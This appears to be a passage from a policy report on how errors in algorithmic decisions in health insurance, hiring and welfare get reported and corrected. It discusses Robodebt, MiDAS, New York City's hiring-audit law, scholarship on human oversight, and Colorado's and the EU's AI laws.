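Health insurance has the best figures on appeals, because US regulators make insurers report them. In 2024, Medicare Advantage insurers decided nearly 53 million requests for advance approval of care, according to KFF, a health-policy research organisation. They refused about 4.1 million in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed refusals. Insurers therefore reversed about 380,000 refusals, or 9% of the total.

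Plans sold through HealthCare.gov, the federal insurance marketplace, have much lower rates of appeal and reversal. KFF found that patients appealed fewer than 1% of the claims these plans denied in 2023, and that insurers upheld 56% of the appealed denials. These claims were usually for care that patients had already received, whereas a Medicare Advantage patient who is refused approval may go without the treatment. Doctors also have more reason to help with an appeal when they are waiting to treat someone.

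Neither set of figures separates AI-influenced decisions from others. They show how often people appeal and what happens when they do, but not how often an algorithm was wrong.

### Why the 81% doesn't apply to everyone

The 81% reversal rate covers only denials that were appealed, so it doesn't establish how often insurers were wrong across all the people they refused. The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict relied on a similar figure when they alleged that the program had an error rate above 90%, because more than 90% of appealed denials were reversed.

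People who appeal are more likely than others who were refused to have a strong case, a doctor who will write a letter, or enough time and energy to argue. An appeal can also succeed because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time, in which case the refusal may have been correct on the evidence the insurer had.

In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department published a better estimate of wrongful refusals. Reviewers examined a random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest Medicare Advantage insurers issued during one week in June 2019, and found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

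The two figures are compatible. Out of 1,000 refusals, 130 would be wrong. At the 2024 rates, people would appeal 115 of the 1,000 and win 93. If all 93 successful appeals were against wrong refusals, appeals corrected 72% of the mistakes. If most succeeded only because people added missing paperwork, appeals may have corrected very few of the 130. Finding out which is closer to the truth requires a sample of people who did not appeal, and the 2019 sample is too small and too old to show this for 2024.

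A low reversal rate, like a low override rate, doesn't show that the original decisions were right, because the person deciding the appeals may be copying the AI system's scores.

### Two complaints in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has regulated hiring algorithms since 2023. Employers that use one to substantially assist or replace a hiring decision must have it audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law largely in response to complaints.

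The department received two complaints from July 2023 to June 2025, according to an audit the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The auditors tested the complaint route by calling 311, the city's general helpline, about hiring tools. Operators misrouted three-quarters of the test calls, which never reached the department.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' compliance and found one problem. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. The auditors were not a court, and an employer may have had a good defense, but close legal judgments can't explain so large a difference.

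Complaints were probably scarce partly because the law relies on employers to notify applicants. Applicants who aren't notified have no reason to complain, so an agency that relies on complaints hears nothing about the employers most likely to be breaking the law. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) had already found that only 18 of the 391 employers checked had posted bias audits and only 13 had posted notices. Some of the others may not have used such a tool, or may have decided that theirs fell outside the law, but an outsider can't tell which.

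### Robodebt: winning appeals without stopping the system

Australia's Robodebt scheme received many complaints. It used arithmetic rather than AI, but a machine-learning system could fail in the same way. The computer took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then claimed benefits with no income in the second half. Averaging gave her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she appeared to have hidden income while on benefits. People in her position had to prove otherwise, often with payslips from years before.

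Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law. After complaints surged around the end of 2016, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated. Its April 2017 report recommended clearer letters and better support for recipients, and the averaging continued. A royal commission later found that officials had misled the Ombudsman.

In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaged income did not prove a debt. Other rulings also went against the government. Each ruling cancelled or reopened only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions at that level. An appeal could have led to a public ruling that affected everyone. The government chose not to appeal, and so kept the method in use.

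The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, while a test case was before the Federal Court. It then conceded in that case that the debt was invalid. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In its 2023 report, the royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

This is like the employer in the hiring example correcting the dates of applicants who complain but continuing to use the date reader. More complaints might not have helped, because the department already had enough information to find the cause, and nobody who received it was both able and willing to stop the scheme.

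### Why people don't report discrimination

Victims of discrimination rarely report it even when they recognise it. The EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights surveyed about 25,500 people from immigrant and ethnic-minority backgrounds for a 2017 report. Of those who felt they had suffered discrimination, 12% had reported the most recent incident or made a complaint about it. People often didn't report incidents because they thought nothing would change.

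Discrimination by an AI system is harder to recognise. An applicant who receives a standard rejection letter may not know that software scored the application. A prospective tenant may hear only that the landlord chose someone else. Even people who know about the system see only their own result. In the hiring example, the system recommends rejecting 70% of group B and 56% of group A. Because most applicants in both groups are turned down, a rejected applicant from group B has little reason to suspect discrimination. Derek Mobley suspected Workday's software after more than 100 rejections, but few applicants will be rejected that often through one company's product.

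Some people may not report an error or appeal because they fear retaliation. An applicant may want to apply to the same employer again, a tenant may need a reference, and a benefit claimant may have to deal with the same office next month. Retaliation is the most common allegation in charges to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, and appears in about half of them. This suggests that the fear has some basis, though it doesn't show how often employers retaliate.

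In a 2012 study, the US Federal Trade Commission guided 1,001 consumers through their own credit reports. About a quarter found a potentially important error, and for roughly a fifth of all participants, at least one credit agency changed the report after a dispute. Many participants would probably never have checked their reports without this help. Credit reports are also much easier to check than hiring scores, because people know whether they missed a payment.

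A low number of complaints about an AI system is poor evidence that it works well. If an employer improves its notices, complaints may rise while the tool stays the same, so the provider and regulators should not treat the increase as a sign that the tool has become worse.

### Public incident databases

Anyone can look up past failures in public collections such as the AI Incident Database, which opened in 2020 and has more than a thousand entries, including Robodebt and Amazon's recruitment tool. Its editors group reports about the same event into one incident. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs an AI Incidents Monitor that finds incidents automatically in news articles. In its draft guidance, the Commission aims to align EU reporting with the OECD's definitions where possible.

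An employer can search these databases before buying a tool, and a researcher can see that the same kind of failure has happened in several countries. An applicant's lawyer might find other people with the same complaint.

The databases depend mainly on journalism, so they are much better at recording a wrongful arrest than 600 unpublicized rejections. To be recorded, an event usually has to be visible, dramatic and reported in a language that the editors or software cover. The databases also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many decisions each system made without incident. A rise in entries could mean more failures, wider use of AI or more reporters covering the subject.

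Reports under Article 73 could fill some of this gap, since providers must file them whether or not the press covers the incident. But Article 73 doesn't require authorities to publish the reports, and the large-scale limit would leave out most individual cases.

### Building a channel that finds the cause

For the applicant with the misread dates, an effective way to report errors starts with the rejection letter, which should state that software scored the application, list the main facts it used and explain how to challenge them. An applicant can correct a specific statement such as "The system recorded no employment from 2019 to 2024" in a minute, but "Your profile was not among the strongest" gives them no fact to correct. Recruiters should be able to report errors through the same process, because they see many more files than any applicant does.

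Each report needs a case number that links it to the log entry, so that the person handling it can see the input and the version of the system that processed it. It also needs a deadline and a set next step if the deadline passes. Medicare Advantage has a good model. If an insurer upholds its own refusal to cover care, it must send the case to an independent reviewer without waiting for the patient to ask. For the hiring tool, the employer could acknowledge a report within two days and answer within two weeks, before it fills the job.

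Someone then has to group the reports by likely cause. Suppose reports of misread dates arrive at random, about one a month on average. Four or more would arrive in only about 2% of months, or about once in four years, so it is sensible to investigate when a month brings four. An employer would miss this pattern if it filed each report under the applicant's name, or if it sent applicants' reports to the legal department and recruiters' reports to technical support.

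The person who investigates an error report needs authority to suspend the system, or at least the faulty part (for example, the part that reads dates), without first persuading the manager who bought it. Australia's Robodebt scheme continued partly because the people who heard the complaints could not suspend it and those with the authority to do so wanted the savings. When a public authority has such an incentive to keep a system running, an outside body such as an equality agency may be the only realistic check on it.

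Repairing the software helps only future applicants. To help the other 119, the employer can run the corrected date reader over every stored CV and pick out the people whose dates change. If that produces 150 files, a recruiter can reread them in 30 hours at 12 minutes each. This works only if the employer still has the CVs, which is another drawback of deleting them after six months.

Between 2013 and 2015, the Michigan unemployment agency's computer system, MiDAS, accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. The agency later rechecked the cases, whether or not the person had appealed. It reversed about 85% of some 40,000 fraud findings that the computer had made alone, and 44% of about 22,600 in which a person had taken some part. Many people whose findings were reversed had already paid penalties or lost tax refunds, and the state had to return about $21 million.

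## Should the law rely on these safeguards?

After a class-action lawsuit over MiDAS, Michigan promised that a person would take part in every finding of fraud. But when the agency rechecked findings in which staff had taken part, it reversed 44% of them. Critics say that in many laws, too, lawmakers have reflexively added a person when a system failed. They are right that human review on its own is a poor way to prevent wrong or discriminatory decisions. It is easier to defend as a way of giving people a hearing, but that argument better supports review for people who ask for it than having a recruiter confirm every rejection.

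### What is the person for?

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) calls this reflex the "MABA-MABA trap", after engineers' lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Pairing a person with a computer can add flexibility to speed and consistency, as such lists suggest, but it can just as easily combine the person's slowness and bias with the computer's rigidity. Adding a computer also changes the person's job. Staff who used to judge cases must now stay alert for rare errors, which people do badly.

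Laws also seldom specify what the person is supposed to achieve. Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes the person could serve, applied here to the recruiter in the hiring example.

| Purpose | What the recruiter would do | Does it depend on catching errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Fix mistakes, allow for unusual circumstances, counter bias | Yes |
| Resilience | Take over when the system breaks down | Partly, since someone must notice the breakdown |
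| Justification | Give applicants reasons | No, but the recruiter may make them up afterwards |
| Dignity | Treat the applicant as a person | No |
| Accountability | Answer for the decision | No, but it is unfair without real control |
| Standing in | Show that the employer has done something | No |
| Friction | Slow the process down | No |
| "Warm body" | Keep a job | No |
| Interface | Help applicants deal with the system | No |

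Lawmakers who want human reviewers to correct a system's errors should require evidence that they do. That evidence is unnecessary if the purpose is only to slow decisions down, since a slow reviewer does that even while missing every error. The purposes of human review can also conflict. For example, keeping doctors in a process mainly to protect their jobs may harm patients if the system does better without them.

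Crootof and colleagues used the 2021 draft of the AI Act as a bad example. It required deployers to follow the provider's instructions on oversight but gave them no oversight duty of their own, so nobody was responsible for the person and the system together. The final Act partly fixes this by requiring deployers to appoint competent overseers with training and authority. But it still divides responsibility between the provider and the deployer, and its stated aim of minimising risks to fundamental rights gives a recruiter little guidance on how to handle an applicant's file.

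A regulator will also struggle to check whether an overseer can do the job. Bauer (2026), who runs a compliance firm, points out in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that an inspector can see that a company appointed and trained someone, but not whether that person would notice a wrong output. Testing the overseer with planted errors would give the inspector a rough measure, but neither the AI Act nor Colorado's statute requires such tests.

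### Green's objection: a false sense of security

Ben Green, who co-wrote the online experiments on bail scores, makes the most direct case against oversight rules. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 such policies and finds that most people cannot do the oversight expected of them, and that by assuming they can, the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty or controversial tools. An agency can answer doubts about a risk score by saying that a caseworker has the last word, while the company that sold the score can say it is only advice. If the decision turns out badly, both can blame the caseworker.

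Green would first require the agency to justify using an algorithm for that decision at all, and to produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the tool only with democratic approval. The Dutch tax authority would have had trouble at the first stage, because it would have had to explain how officials could correct a fraud score without seeing the reasons for it.

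Good evidence about oversight is scarce, so a strict test under this proposal could block tools that would have improved on unaided staff. An agency that can't use a tool continues with those staff, and it has probably never measured their error rate either. A small trial with planted errors could supply some of the evidence without putting anyone's benefits at risk. The proposal's second stage has no obvious equivalent for private employers, because they have no electorate to ask.

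Green's worry about false security would weaken if reviewers caught most errors, but Green's argument that even ideal oversight can lend legitimacy to an unjust tool would be just as strong. For example, if a score treats foreign nationality as a sign of fraud, an official who corrects every miscalculation in it is still helping to apply it.

### Who takes the blame?

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the nearest human operator can take the blame for a failure they barely controlled, protecting the technology much as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling-water level, and the operators relied on misleading readings. Newspapers still reported the accident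 mainly as human error.

The fatal Uber crash in Arizona followed a similar course. The car's software failed to recognise the pedestrian, and Uber's self-driving mode switched off the automatic braking that came with the car. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault. Prosecutors later charged the safety driver but not the company, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been watching a television show, but Uber had given her the kind of monitoring job in which people's attention reliably slips.

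Elish writes about public blame, mostly after well-publicised accidents, and does not address legal liability. Wrongly rejecting a job applicant rarely makes the news, and American employment discrimination law generally holds the employer liable, not the individual recruiter. Elish's argument therefore applies less to hiring than to policing or child protection, where one bad decision can attract wide press coverage.

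Medicine has a closer parallel. Many American states require doctors to consult a database before prescribing opioids, whose software assigns each patient a risk score. The company behind the score insists that it doesn't replace a doctor's judgment. But as Crootof and colleagues point out, a doctor who overrules the score risks prosecution for overprescribing. That risk limits the doctor's freedom to make a decision they are responsible for.

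Companies can shift blame onto each other in the same way. Because Colorado divides fault between developer and deployer, a developer could argue that the employer's reviewer should have caught the tool's mistake. The more the law relies on reviewers, the stronger that argument becomes. Review can still be useful, but if a reviewer has only thirty seconds per file, whoever set that limit should be responsible for the mistakes it causes the reviewer to miss.

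### The case for a human decision

Defenders of human review argue first that people can use information an automated system lacks. The hotline workers in Allegheny County heard a caller's account, which the risk score left out, and a benefits officer can ask why a claimant missed an appointment. Current language models can ask that too, so this advantage is shrinking. A named official can also testify, explain a decision and lose their job over it. Some people think that a person facing a serious decision is owed a human being who listens.

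Governments have widely accepted some version of this view. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU and the United States among those that have endorsed having important algorithmic decisions reviewed by a human with final authority.

Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, found no general justification for such a right against the state. A person who wants an accurate decision may do better with a machine. Human reasoning can be as opaque as software. And having a human official operate the software doesn't reduce the power it gives the state. Huq tentatively prefers a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, and The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes the idea more broadly as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Huq's point about accuracy is hard to rebut. In the hiring example, the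 first recruiter's review raised the number of wrong decisions from 600 to 630, so an applicant who cared only about the chance of a correct result should have preferred no review.

Other scholars deny that accuracy settles the matter. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) argues that machines aren't necessarily better just because people decide badly, and that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson argue on democratic grounds that anyone who dispenses justice should also be subject to the law they apply, and a review on Jotwell, a site for legal scholarship, endorses their argument. A computer can't be put on trial as a judge can. This is a good reason to want human judges, but a weaker reason to want human recruiters, who don't dispense justice in anything like the same sense.

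In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) propose a narrower individual right to challenge an AI decision, modelled on due process and added to broader regulation. This right is less vulnerable to Huq's objections than a right to have a person decide first. If a system decides 10,000 applications, the reviewer has to make better decisions than the system only on the few hundred that people dispute, and those people bring facts the system lacked. The weakness of this approach is that most people never appeal.

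The mere presence of a person may also matter less to the public than the defenders assume. Crootof and colleagues cite a study by Martin and Waldman in which people saw legal decisions as less legitimate the more AI was involved. But whether the data had been gathered for that decision or bought from a third party made a much bigger difference.

### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are unreliable and asks how to design institutions that allow for this. Democracies already do so. They don't count on every politician and official being competent and honest, so they hold elections, divide powers and let courts review decisions.

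Laux would apply six principles of this kind to overseers. They should justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, hold limited powers, answer to courts or other bodies, and work transparently. An employer could apply some of these principles by giving reviewers fixed terms, having two of them decide disputed cases, and publishing override rates for each group of applicants.

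Green and Laux draw on similar evidence but differ mostly on what should happen by default. Green would keep the tool out of use until someone shows that oversight works, while Laux concentrates on making fallible oversight safer. Laux's approach suits public agencies better than private firms. At a firm, the managers who would check the reviewers often also want cases finished quickly, so an outside body, such as a regulator, has to do some of the checking.

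### What other safeguards can catch

Crootof and colleagues suggest that lawmakers can often reach the same goals without involving a person in each decision. Their paper doesn't measure how well the alternatives work, but the hiring example shows roughly what problems each alternative could find.

| Safeguard | What it could catch | What it would miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias testing before release | Misread dates; a gap between groups in the test data | Effects of the employer's own threshold and recruiters | Provider's time for each version |
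| Impact assessment | A bad reason for using the tool; a group nobody had considered | Faults nobody thought to look for | Staff time before launch and after changes |
| Independent audit | The 0.68 ratio; reviews that take one second | Most individual mistakes; later changes | Fees and access to data |
| Ban on a use | All harm from that use | Harm from whatever replaces it | The tool's benefits |
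| Liability | Harm that a victim can prove | Harm that nobody discovers | Lawsuits, compensation and insurance |

Testing before release takes far less work than any other way of finding a mechanical fault. Suppose the tool misreads the dates on 2% of CVs. If the provider tries it on 200 CVs whose dates it already knows, it has a 1 − 0.98<sup>200</sup>, or about 98%, chance of seeing the fault at least once. At 12 minutes a CV, the test takes 40 hours, and the repair helps every customer. Without it, recruiters at every employer would have to find the same fault one file at a time. But the provider could not learn from any test that a local factory's closure explains forty applicants' career gaps.

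The value of assessments and audits depends on who carries them out and whether anyone checks them. Railways, nuclear plants and medical devices are regulated directly or need a licence that an authority can refuse, whereas most providers of Annex III systems assess themselves. Researchers who checked employers under New York City's audit law found that few had posted audits, which shows what can happen when enforcement is weak.

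A ban makes the most sense for a tool that does harm even when it works. Some people fear police facial recognition because it makes mass surveillance easy. Crootof and colleagues think a human check, such as an officer confirming each match, would do nothing about that fear and could amount to "ethics washing". The AI Act already bans a few uses, including most systems that infer employees' emotions at work. But a ban also prevents useful results, such as a correct match that would have identified a violent offender.

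Liability gives companies a reason to look for faults that no rule lists. But the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, which EU countries must put into national law by 9 December 2026, covers injury, damaged property and lost data. Under its preamble, discrimination alone does not trigger liability, so a rejected applicant has to rely on ordinary discrimination law.

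Contracts could fill part of the gap between companies. Bauer suggests that a provider could promise to pay if its human backup fails. If a customer can prove only half of the failures, the payment must be at least double the loss to cover the customer's losses on average. Courts in some countries may refuse to enforce a penalty that large. The money would also go to the employer, not the applicant.

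### Colorado's exchange

Colorado chose between these approaches twice. Its 2024 AI Act required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also required deployers to run risk-management programmes and carry out impact assessments, and it required reports to the attorney general. The Act entitled people to notice, a chance to correct their data and an appeal, with human review where technically feasible. In May 2026, before the Act took effect, Colorado replaced it with a law that dropped the duty of care, the programmes, the assessments and the reports, but kept notice, records, correction and review.

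The 2024 Act would have required the employer in the hiring example to assess its tool for discrimination, and the employer would probably have found the adverse-impact ratio of 0.68. Nobody has to calculate that ratio under the 2026 Act. The remaining rights help with the 600 individual mistakes, but even an applicant who uses all of them can't see the gap between the groups.

Supporters of the change say the old duties were too heavy. Governor Jared Polis warned of a "complex compliance regime" even as he signed the 2024 Act, and both houses passed the replacement by overwhelming majorities, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Discrimination in automated decisions also remains illegal under existing state law, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), which adds that the new Act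 is still broader than California's rules because it covers insurance, public benefits and systems that merely influence a decision.

The privacy group EPIC disagrees. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), it objects that the legislature removed "many important safety and testing requirements", that many of the industries likely to use these systems are exempt, and that individuals can't sue companies under the Act. The last objection applies to the 2024 Act too, which also left enforcement to the attorney general.

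The lost duties matter least to people who can already prove discrimination. They can still sue under older laws, and the new Act voids contract terms that would shift a company's liability for its own discrimination to someone else. The duties matter much more to people who will never find out that they were discriminated against, especially now that federal agencies have stopped looking for disparate impact. But careless employers might have written poor assessments, and the attorney general's office, with the equivalent of less than half an employee for the job, would have read few of them. Because the 2024 Act never took effect, nobody can measure what Colorado lost by dropping these duties.

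The legislature also had to consider a lawsuit from xAI, which had argued that the 2024 Act violated free speech and equal protection. The federal Justice Department moved to join the case, mainly to challenge the rules on algorithmic discrimination. Dropping those rules removed much of what was being challenged. It didn't necessarily end the case, because the court's order suspending enforcement expressly covers any replacement law passed in the same session. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the suspension covers violations up to 14 days after the court rules on a new request that xAI had until 11 June to file.

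### Europe's delay

The European Union kept most of the kinds of duty that Colorado dropped but postponed them by 16 months for Annex III systems. Critics who consider the Act too burdensome are not satisfied. Vera Lúcia Raposo, in Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the July amendments "more cosmetic than real". Technical standards are unfinished, and those in preparation have to suit hospitals, schools and police forces. Too few bodies are qualified to certify products under several laws at once. A company that couldn't comply in 2026 for lack of a standard may still be unable to comply in December 2027. Raposo adds that confusing rules favour companies with the most lawyers, and doubts that such rules protect anyone's rights.

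The Good Lobby, a civic advocacy organisation, similarly objects that "a delay is not a solution". When the Commission first proposed the delay, Caroli's *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* put more of the blame on national governments. Companies can comply without the standards, which are voluntary, but nobody can enforce the Act in a country that hasn't set up its authorities.

The changes matter more to affected people than the word "cosmetic" suggests. The same amendments weakened the duty to train staff and made equality bodies go through another authority to get documents, but they also let more employers use sensitive data to look for bias.

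The European Commission estimated in its 2021 proposal that the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of supplying an average high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. It expected human oversight to cost the deployer €5,000 to €8,000 a year. These figures predate the final text, and the oversight figure looks low. At €35 an hour and 12 minutes a file, it would pay for reading about 700 to 1,150 files, or at most a fifth of the 6,000 rejections in the hiring example.

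Rights bodies worry about the people affected by these systems during the postponement. The EU's two data protection bodies raised concerns about the delay in a joint opinion in January 2026. Over 16 months, the employer in the example would reject about 8,000 applicants on the tool's recommendation, 800 of them wrongly. Data protection and discrimination law still cover those applicants, but the AI Act does not yet require the employer to keep a log or appoint a competent overseer. The gap could last much longer for tools covered by the exemption for older systems.
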